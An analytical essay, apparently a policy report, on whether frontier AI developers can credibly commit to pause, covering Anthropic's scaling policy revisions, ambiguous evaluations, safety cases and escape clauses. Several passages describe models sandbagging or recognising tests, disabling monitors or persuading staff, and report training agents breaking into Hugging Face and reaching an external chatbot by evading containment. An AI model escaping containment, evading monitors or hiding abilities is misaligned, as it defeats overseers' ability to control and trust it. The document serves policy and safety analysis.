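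The trial is still decent evidence against a very large effect from those models when novices use them. Righetti, one of its senior authors, says it led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' risk forecasts also converged after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. But Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attack harder. An attack would be easier with more skilled users or better models, which the trial also could not cover, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

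In February 2026, Karnofsky argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort and a well-resourced randomised trial. He does not name the trial, but it was almost certainly the one by Hong and colleagues. Anthropic had announced that it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the charity Sentinel Bio, and Hong and colleagues list both organisations as funders.

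By April 2026, Anthropic thought that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the novice threshold, according to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of its assessment. The uncertainty is now about more skilled users. In a September 2026 report covered by the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic said that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence for current models is "no longer certain".

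### The grey zone

Karnofsky calls Anthropic's position with Opus 4 the "grey zone", where a developer can neither make a good case that risk is low nor convince a broad audience that it is high. He thinks the zone could be vast and expects Anthropic to spend a long time in it.

In the grey zone, whether a developer stops depends on where it places the burden of proof. A developer that stops unless it can show that risk is low will stop there, while one that stops only if it can show that risk is high will carry on. They act alike when the evidence is clear. On the threshold for helping novices with biological weapons, about eleven months passed between Anthropic's failure to rule out the danger and its judgement that a model had probably crossed the threshold. A developer that waited for the later judgement would wait almost twice as long as the six-month buffer in the earlier example. It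 might wait longer still for evidence that would persuade a government.

The grey zone is wider for some dangers than for others. OpenAI took less than four months to go from being unable to rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks to confirming that it was. One likely reason is that testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated network, so the test can come close to the dangerous act. They cannot do the same for a pandemic, and they cannot safely find out whether a very capable model would seize control if it had the chance. The grey zone is therefore likely to be widest for a model seizing control, the danger that worries pessimists most and motivates their case for a halt.

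The grey zone undermines an important part of the original plan for conditional pauses. METR's 2023 proposal allowed a developer to continue if less careful competitors would not stop, provided it told the authorities that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate catastrophic risk. A developer in the grey zone could not honestly say that. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a company would reach early enough to avoid serious risk and late enough to persuade the world to act. He thinks a company that stopped alone in the grey zone would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

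Pessimists can accept almost all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. If nobody can show that the risk is low, they see continued development as a gamble with other people's lives. But the lack of evidence also makes a halt harder to secure, because governments will ask for compelling evidence of danger, which nobody has. For loss of control, that evidence might not arrive until it was too late to act on it.

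The disagreement is thus partly about which mistake is worse. In May 2025 a false alarm would have done little harm beyond extra computing costs, some blocked questions from legitimate users and a good deal of staff time. When the precaution is a long pause that competitors do not join, a false alarm could make a company lose its place at the frontier. Pessimists would accept that loss, while Karnofsky doubts that a lone pause would do much to improve safety.

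### Pressure to find models safe

The consequences of a positive result can also affect how a company reads its tests. Anthropic's old policy required very demanding safeguards at its higher thresholds for weapons and automated research. By Karnofsky's account, people generally understood these safeguards to include protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought their models might well cross those thresholds within about two years, and he saw no plausible way to have that protection ready by then without pausing development or slowing it drastically. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and there was similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track.

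Karnofsky does not think the pressure he describes led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. He is not neutral, since he had been pushing since February 2025 for the rewrite that removed the pause commitment, and his account supports that rewrite. But the account is more credible because it is uncomfortable for an employee to say this about his own company. It also fits the ASL-3 case, in which Anthropic erred on the side of caution when its safeguards were nearly ready and a positive result would not stop the release. The pressure Karnofsky describes concerned thresholds at which a positive result might have stopped the company.

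A company that commits to pause if a test shows that a threshold has been crossed has a reason to want a result below the threshold. This is a serious problem for conditional pauses, and ambiguous evidence makes it worse, because staff can choose between two defensible readings without falsifying anything. Karnofsky's solution is to loosen the link between the result and the pause. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and he expects the company to write them more honestly because an unwelcome conclusion carries no drastic penalty. He may be right, but a pessimist wants an unwelcome conclusion to lead to a stop.

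Removing the penalty does not guarantee good evidence either. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from automated research as very low. Anthropic let METR review that section, and METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One piece of evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought that it revealed little about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR's criticism means that Anthropic had claimed more confidence than its published evidence justified, though the risk may still have been low.

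### How far the remedies go

One remedy is to assume that a threshold has been crossed whenever tests cannot rule it out, as Anthropic's previous policy did on paper. This approach handles ambiguous test results well, and it worked in May 2025. Under this rule, poor tests lead to more stopping when safeguards are not ready, which is what pessimists want.

The rule fails when a test gives a clear but wrong result. A model that sandbagged well, or that had a dangerous ability nobody had thought to test, could look clearly safe. The rule is also the version of a conditional pause that burdens a company most, so it adds to the pressure that Karnofsky describes. The people deciding whether a model is "sufficiently far" below a threshold would know that answering no might force the company to pause.

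Better trials could reduce the uncertainty. Righetti proposes large randomised trials about twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model still predict what people can do. The summer trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a frontier developer, but it took a team of four more than a year. Righetti admits that the proposal makes sense only where a company can reverse its decisions. If a trial reveals a danger, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it still controls, but it cannot recall weights it has published. The proposal also doesn't work if the stakes between trials are intolerably high, as pessimists think they will be with very powerful AI.

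Outside testers address the conflict of interest more directly, since they don't lose a product if a model crosses a threshold. To do the job well, they need access much like an employee's, including to unreleased models, models without their safeguards, and internal records of how staff use the models. Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that outsiders already had too little access and that tighter security would make it harder to get. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports still depend largely on what the company chooses to report about itself. Anthropic requires outside review of the reports only in certain circumstances, though it has since gone further by adopting embedded evaluators.

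METR's review suggests that outsiders will criticise a company that gives them access, but also that reviewing a finished report is too slow. In May, METR (2026) announced its review of a finding from February, and the review did not cover the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Testers who work inside the company could keep up better.

It is harder to make outside testers independent than to give them access. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits best qualified to review the company. He also expects government agencies to be reluctant to judge individual companies in public. Outside testers can reduce bias in how a company interprets its results and sometimes improve elicitation, but even fully independent testers would have the same weak tests and could not make an ambiguous result conclusive.

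The remedy that comes closest to addressing the pessimists' deepest worry is to examine the model's internals as well as its answers. If researchers could reliably identify the internal activity that goes with recognising a test or holding back an ability, a model could no longer pass just by behaving well. Anthropic's February Risk Report includes interpretability research, which tries to determine what a model's internal activity represents, but describes it as exploratory. The company also analysed the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of part of that model's system card.

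Pessimists would find a method useful only if it could show that a dangerous ability or intention is absent, which is much harder than finding one that is present. Researchers can practise on models in which they have planted a flaw, but a method that finds planted flaws may miss one that arose during training. A clean result would then give the developer false confidence.

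## The safeguards: what would have to be shown before work continues

A conditional pause lasts until the developer's safeguards are adequate, so its strictness depends on what counts as adequate. This matters more when tests are inconclusive, because a developer that treats a model as dangerous unless it can show otherwise will often have only its safeguards to justify continuing.

### Near and far standards

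Developers have defined safeguards well for dangers they expected soon and poorly for more distant ones. In October 2024, seven months before it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic published descriptions of the safeguards it planned for that level. They were not binding, but staff knew roughly what they had to build. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never clearly defined the standards for the next level, ASL-4, and the company dropped the tier in February 2026. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap, because it leaves the details of the safeguards for Critical models undecided until a model reaches that level, as Astra did in 2026.

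*Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, a press account, describes the vagueness as deliberate. Anthropic did not know what future systems would be able to do, and expected to define the higher levels as evidence arrived. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the promise weak because the developer writes the standard when it most wants to meet it.

Security was an exception, because companies could borrow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by METR's policy director, describes its levels. The lowest match ordinary commercial practice. Security Level 3 (SL3) should keep out hacking groups without state backing. SL4 would protect a model's weights from most state operations, and SL5, the highest, would have to withstand the most capable states' highest-priority operations.

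RAND judges that SL5 protection is "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community, according to an unofficial restatement of Anthropic's February announcement, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One developer told Painter that to reach even a lower level, a start-up of 30 people might have to stop its research and put everybody on security.

A pessimist would see an unattainable standard as a reason to stop, but Anthropic reorganised its policy instead. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes SL4 only among recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following alone. Anthropic also replaced its lists of future safeguards with a more general test of whether a developer can make a "strong argument" that its models are safe.

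To make that argument at the threshold for automated research, a developer would need to show that neither a top-tier state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It would also need to show that the models had not acquired dangerous goals in training, or were otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By then AI might be doing much of the analysis, so reviewers would have to consider whether the models had tampered with the evidence. Anthropic plans more modest steps regardless of what its competitors do. It intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, pursue ambitious security projects, and test its models' alignment systematically. These steps are useful, but a company could complete them all and still lack a strong argument.

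### Campos's comparison with risk management

Other dangerous industries have been deciding for decades whether their safeguards are adequate. In October 2023 Simeon Campos, who was then helping to draft AI standards, compared RSPs with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk. Under ISO 31000, an organisation first decides how much risk it may take. It then looks for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each possibility is, and changes its plans until the remaining risk is within the limit. After that, it monitors the risk and reports on it.

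Campos's first complaint was that RSPs set limits on what a model could do without saying how much risk was acceptable at those limits. METR's example of a biological weapons threshold was a model that could bring most people with a life sciences degree up to the level of a specialist. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10% of them, which nobody can answer without a stated risk tolerance.

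The policies also did not estimate likelihood. Anthropic's first policy called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model (the term then covered models as well as safeguards) could survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. American regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs to keep the theoretical chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Campos asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. This was an informal survey of people Campos knew, so the numbers deserve little weight. But if a policy states no risk tolerance, a company can't use it to judge whether risks that size would be too high.

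The remaining gap was that RSPs did not search systematically for unknown risks. They tested mainly for known dangers, and such tests can miss accidents like Chernobyl, which the plant's engineers had not thought possible. Campos gave the example of AI abilities that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

Engineers can calculate the chance of a reactor accident because they know how reactors fail, but Campos conceded that nobody understands large AI models nearly as well, so any number would rest heavily on opinion. Campos saw this as a reason for more caution, since under ordinary risk management a developer that cannot show that the risk is acceptable has failed. A rough number would at least let outsiders see how much risk a company was accepting on their behalf.

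Companies have since narrowed the gap in identifying risks. Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess and how each might come about. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the catastrophic and systemic risks defined in Californian and European law and draws on ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. These documents don't guarantee that anyone will foresee a disaster like Chernobyl, but they let outsiders see more of what the companies looked for.

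There has been less progress on likelihood and tolerance. Anthropic now assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, but its policy does not require a probability. In version 2.2, the company promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but gave no figure. Under version 3.0, it instead explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is more candid than an undefined limit but also looser, because the risk a company can justify grows with the benefits it expects.

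The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of evaluations and its work with external testers. It gives xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. The ranking compares companies with one another, so a high rank does not mean that a company's risks are acceptable.

### How a safety case works

The most developed way to show that safeguards are adequate is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already rely on safety cases. The developer makes a specific claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and provides evidence for each. A reviewer then looks for false claims and for dangers the argument leaves out.

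Suppose a developer wants to continue training a model that can break into well-defended computers. The developer might claim that the training run will not cause serious harm outside the company, because the model cannot reach the internet and, if it did, staff would stop it before it did much damage. As evidence, the developer could offer the results of deliberate attempts to break out and records of how quickly its monitors caught them. A good reviewer would ask what happens if the model disables the monitors or persuades an employee to help it. If the company later wanted to let staff use the model with internet access, it would need a new case, because the old one depended on keeping the model offline.

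The easiest safety case to make is that a model is too weak to do harm. Painter said in February 2025 that existing safety cases were essentially of this kind and were getting harder to make. On METR's AI research tasks, which take skilled people eight hours, models already did about as well as those people did in their first two hours. Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak, it has to show that it can contain and monitor the model, or that the model would not do harm even if it could. Painter expected this to be difficult.

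Arguments that rely on several layers of protection can also be weaker than they look. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a thousand times. If a single flaw can defeat all three, they could fail together as often as one time in ten. OpenAI's agents exploited a weakness of this sort in the break-in at Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, they used an internal service for storing software packages both to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart and to reach the internet. An argument that counted the separation between agents and the separation from the internet as independent would have overstated the protection.

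### What OpenAI adopted

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard when each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

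Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a system of reviews. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a review of both its behaviour and its safeguards before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, and teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Monitors cover everything the models produce. If one detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and the work stops automatically. An incident on 20 September showed the need for an automatic stop. An agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a flaw in the system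 that looks up internet addresses. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours.

This is evidence a reviewer can examine and test. The case becomes harder to make when staff start using the model in their daily work. The model can then reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code, so the company has to rely less on containment and more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI tests alignment before this step, for example by checking whether a model tries to get around security restrictions. But a model that recognises such a test may behave differently afterwards, when it has access to the systems OpenAI uses to build its successors.

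OpenAI also decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees the leaders.

### Westover's objection

Westover doubts that outside reviewers would solve the problem. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe if it is capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers would have to rely on their own judgement of long, complicated arguments. Their conclusions would be controversial, and they would face heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Lawmakers could not easily fix this by writing a standard, because they would not know what to put in it. Without a standard,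 reviewers could favour some companies over others.

OpenAI's admission about rigour supports the claim that the methods are weak. It is less certain that weak methods would lead to lax approval, because a reviewer who finds every case unconvincing could also refuse them all. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's assessment of automated research, but it had no power to delay anything, so its example does not show how reviewers would behave if a refusal cost a company billions of dollars.

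Even fairly strict reviewers might not be strict enough, because they have to be right every time. Suppose every model in a series is too dangerous to continue with, and reviewers have a 5% chance of mistakenly approving each one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval after n reviews is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after ten reviews and 64% after twenty. Several companies each releasing a few models a year would soon reach those numbers of reviews. A halt avoids this series of decisions, although governments would have to keep renewing it and could mistakenly lift it too soon.

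Westover thinks governments should use risk assessment when they decide how fast AI should advance. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls a well-run system based on assessed risk ideal, because it would give companies a reason to agree on safer methods that were ten times less efficient. But the group worries that such a system depends on subjective judgements, so it works badly under an incompetent or malicious government.

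### Work that the standards caused

Defenders of conditional pauses have some evidence that a demanding standard can make a company safer even if its safety case is imperfect. METR and Karnofsky designed RSPs partly to put this kind of pressure on companies, since a company that says it needs a certain safeguard before it can safely go further will be embarrassed to reach that point without it. Painter has seen such policies lead companies to hire people and spend money on security and safety work that they would otherwise have neglected. Managers who had regarded this work as good publicity realised that it could delay their products.

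The best example is the classifiers that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks in this area without something very like its RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. The company then had to fit them into its products, keep them reliable and cheap to run, handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions they blocked, and get partners that sold access to its models to run them too. This work involved many teams with other priorities, and the RSP gave them a common goal.

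Karnofsky's account is persuasive because he is candid about the drawbacks. He is unsure whether the classifiers were worth the effort. He thinks the focus on protecting model weights may have led Anthropic to neglect many small, unglamorous security improvements. Staff disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required protection against technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available.

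The pressure also faded when the goal became too distant. Karnofsky recalls that Anthropic's work on ASL-4, whose goals were "daunting and abstract", lacked the urgency of its work on ASL-3. The company could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that it would not need the higher level soon. The success with the classifiers is therefore good evidence that the policy works when a company understands the standard and can reach it within a year or two. The policy seems to have produced much less for the models that pessimists worry about most, for which nobody has such a standard.

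### Burden of proof in drug approval

Another reply to Westover is that society already makes companies prove that potentially dangerous products are safe. In the United States, a drug company has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence from controlled trials before selling a new drug. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, even if the FDA has not proved that it is harmful.

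The thalidomide case shows why it matters how regulators treat inconclusive evidence. When the drug's American distributor applied to sell it in 1960, the law allowed a drug onto the market after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, despite repeated pressure from the company. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so the FDA must now actively approve a drug before it can be sold. Kelsey's refusal shows that reviewers under pressure do not always give way, but Congress evidently did not want drug safety to depend on a reviewer's willingness to resist.

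Drug approval is a less reassuring model for very powerful AI. Drug companies can begin with a few volunteers, measure what the drug does, and stop when something goes wrong. AI developers have no comparable trial to test whether a model would seize control. The FDA also has an agreed method, the controlled trial, whereas Westover says AI reviewers have none. Drug approval shows that a government can place the burden of proof on a developer, but not that any AI developer could meet it.

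### Who judges, and what happens when the case is inconclusive

If the pessimists are right that nobody can make an honest safety case for very powerful AI, a strictly enforced requirement for one would halt every model past the threshold. A full halt would cover more, including the weaker models and new methods that bring developers to the threshold. But much of the remaining dispute is about who decides whether a safety case is adequate, and what the developer does if the answer is unclear.

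| | Work stops if the case is inconclusive | Work can continue if the case is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides | Anthropic's policy until February 2026, on paper | Anthropic's policy since then, outside a few listed scenarios |
| An outside body decides | Drug approval, or the plan that Westover criticises | A regulator that must prove danger before it can intervene |

In the grey zone, where most cases will be unclear, the rule for deciding unclear cases may matter more than who decides them. An independent regulator that has to prove danger could do as little to stop work there as a company that does not want to stop. A company that committed to stopping when the evidence is unclear would do better in theory, though it would still be under pressure to find its models safe.

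Pessimists should therefore prefer an outside judge and a rule that unclear cases fail. These terms are close to those of a halt that lasts until someone shows that it is safe to restart development. Anthropic accepts part of this: version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that third parties determine which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. For now, though, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, usually without needing the board's approval. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve.

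OpenAI also wants Congress to require independent assessment and evaluations that models must pass before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *AI policy window*, the company supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. A rule that applies only before deployment would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

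A later proposal from OpenAI would also apply to development. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate at each new threshold before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the threshold would be or what a developer would have to do to pass. Until somebody settles both, a company could support the plan even if it never expected to have to stop.

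## The promise: whether a company can bind itself to stop

Good thresholds, tests and safeguard standards achieve little if a company drops its promise to pause when it would have to stop. Anthropic's record is the best evidence because the company made the first such promise, revised it publicly for two and a half years, and withdrew it before it ever had to pause.

### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

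As late as version 2.2, Anthropic called the RSP "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. But there was always an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it created an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. A competitor that was merely less careful than Anthropic probably would not have qualified.

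In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this exception, which covered a disaster, with a much broader escape clause in a footnote. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. The new clause covered ordinary competition, when a company would most want to avoid a pause.

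Anthropic also loosened more specific commitments. When it published version 2.0, it disclosed several failures to meet the terms of the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the required sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair. But the new version relaxed two of the rules Anthropic had recently missed, by lengthening the interval between tests and dropping the fixed buffer.

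In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the danger from novices depended on large numbers of people getting around a model's refusals, and that theft by a few employees would add little to that danger. Each change had a plausible justification, but anyone relying on the 2023 text had lost several specific assurances before Anthropic changed the main one.

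### What version 3.0 kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons: ambiguous test results made it hard to convince others of the danger, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic could have defined those levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

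The new version separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, keeps this separation.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Novices making known biological or chemical weapons | Maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither misuse nor theft of models makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
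| Expert teams making new weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument, covering well-funded attackers |
| AI sabotage in high-stakes settings | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Carry out security projects, log and check development work, test alignment and find jailbreaks | A strong argument covering states, insiders and the models themselves |

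Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's new policy changes the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements for future models and could lower them if competitors were less careful. Now it begins with weaker requirements and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic retains two commitments to delay, both concerning a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it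 can match them. Both commitments depend on information about competitors that Anthropic may not have. Karnofsky concedes that it is hard to know much about competitors' safeguards or the abilities of models they use only internally, and he describes these commitments mainly as a way to signal Anthropic's intentions.

Since February, Anthropic has made the policy stricter in some ways and looser in others. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. In July it promised to disclose when it removed material from the public versions, but it restricted the complete reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them.

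The company can still rewrite the policy. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. The trust is also only a partial check on the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its stock market listing, concludes that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special share and can overrule the trust if employees support them.

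### Escape clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also has an escape clause, but it is narrower than Anthropic's was. OpenAI can use it only after rigorously confirming that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that a competitor was about to do so. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

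The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Google therefore took much the same position a year before Anthropic did, but it had less of a commitment to withdraw.

These escape clauses can undermine one another. If one developer weakens its safeguards, a second can cite the first, and a third can then cite both. OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's slows this process, but a company can meet it by being only slightly better than the worst. An escape clause makes sense for a company that fears being the only cautious one, but when every company has one, the least careful can release the rest from their promises.

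### The commitment problem

A company benefits today if people believe it will stop later, but when the time comes it may do better by carrying on. Economists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose a company has promised to stop if its model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready, and this has now happened. Stopping would harm the company by 10 units, through lost sales, lost staff and the loss of its place at the frontier. Revising the promise would harm its reputation by 3 units. If the company considers only these losses, it will revise the promise. Anyone who can estimate the two numbers can predict this, so the promise should not reassure them much, even if the managers who made it were sincere.

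The company might also be able to finish the safeguards in time. If that costs 2, it is the cheapest choice, and the promise has done some good, because a company that had made no promise could have skipped the safeguards without harming its reputation. If breaking the promise costs 3, the promise can make the company spend up to 3 on safety.

| Situation | Cost of finishing safeguards | Cost of stopping | Cost of revising and carrying on | Cheapest choice |
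|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are achievable | 2 | 10 | 3 | Finish safeguards |
| Safeguards are not achievable | – | 10 | 3 | Revise |
| Not achievable, but competitors stop too | – | 2 | 3 | Stop |
| Not achievable, with a weakly enforced law | – | 10 | 4 | Revise |
| Not achievable, with a well-enforced law | – | 10 | 12 | Stop |

The cost of stopping falls when competitors stop too, because the company still loses some sales but doesn't fall behind them. A law instead raises the cost of carrying on. In the last two rows, the law imposes a penalty of 18 for carrying on without safeguards. If the company thinks it has an even chance of having to pay, the penalty adds 9 to the cost of carrying on, for a total of 12. If it puts the chance at one in eighteen, the penalty adds only 1.

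The first two rows fairly describe what happened at Anthropic. It built the ASL-3 safeguards because it could do so at a reasonable cost, but revised the policy because it saw no way to reach the higher security levels in time. Karnofsky's main lesson from the episode is that a policy works best when it sets "an ambitious but achievable target", as the example predicts.

A company that abandons its promise on the day it should stop will look worse than one that revises it a year earlier and explains why. Karnofsky gives this as one reason for making the change in February 2026, since waiting until the last possible moment could send other developers a much worse signal. A company that expects to break a promise therefore has good reason to revise it early, so outsiders may seldom see a promise tested.

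The example leaves out harm to other people, which managers may care about a great deal. If they believe their next model could kill millions, they may stop whatever the commercial cost. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. In that case managers would stop mainly because of their beliefs, and the promise would add little. A promise is most useful when managers are tempted to play down the danger, which is also when they are most likely to rewrite it.

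Stopping may also cost less than companies fear, at least for a short time. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its six-week release delay on 30 November 2026, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Johnson reported that Amodei said he might extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January. But one day's share price is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to an open-ended stop in development. Nolan also describes mounting criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, once its closest ally, but it is unclear how much any loss of reputation costs the company.

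### The dispute over broken promises

Karnofsky published *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his defence of version 3.0, on the day of the rewrite. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal when he helped METR develop the idea of RSPs in 2023. He wanted to push companies to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. None of these goals required an unbreakable promise. He does not think responsible companies should slow down when others will not, and says doing so was never part of the plan as he saw it.

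METR's original proposal supports Karnofsky, because it included an escape clause. But the intentions of the people who designed RSPs do not settle what Anthropic promised the public. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have concluded that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. This worked because the crew had orders to ignore him if he asked to be untied, whereas Anthropic had nobody in that role.

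He next argues that rigid promises can lead to bad decisions. A company that has to predict years ahead which safeguards will matter may choose the wrong ones and then work on them anyway. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow its wording and ignore its purpose. If the rule is burdensome enough, people may turn against safety work in general. He wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He also thinks a promise to pause distorted the company's judgement of its own models.

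This is a good argument against writing detailed technical requirements for models that do not yet exist. It is a weaker argument against promising to stop unless someone can show that the risk is acceptable, because that promise doesn't require anyone to predict the right safeguards. The distortion also arises partly because Anthropic judges itself, so it could be a reason to have outsiders enforce the promise rather than to drop it.

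Karnofsky's third argument is that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. They might find it easier to raise money and recruit staff, while Anthropic looked "deluded and over-alarmist". He also thinks a company can argue more credibly for a general slowdown while it is winning, just as a chess player can more credibly offer a draw from a strong position. He does not rule out a future pause by one company, and has written privately about when it might be right, but he doubts that anyone could define those circumstances well enough to commit to pausing in them.

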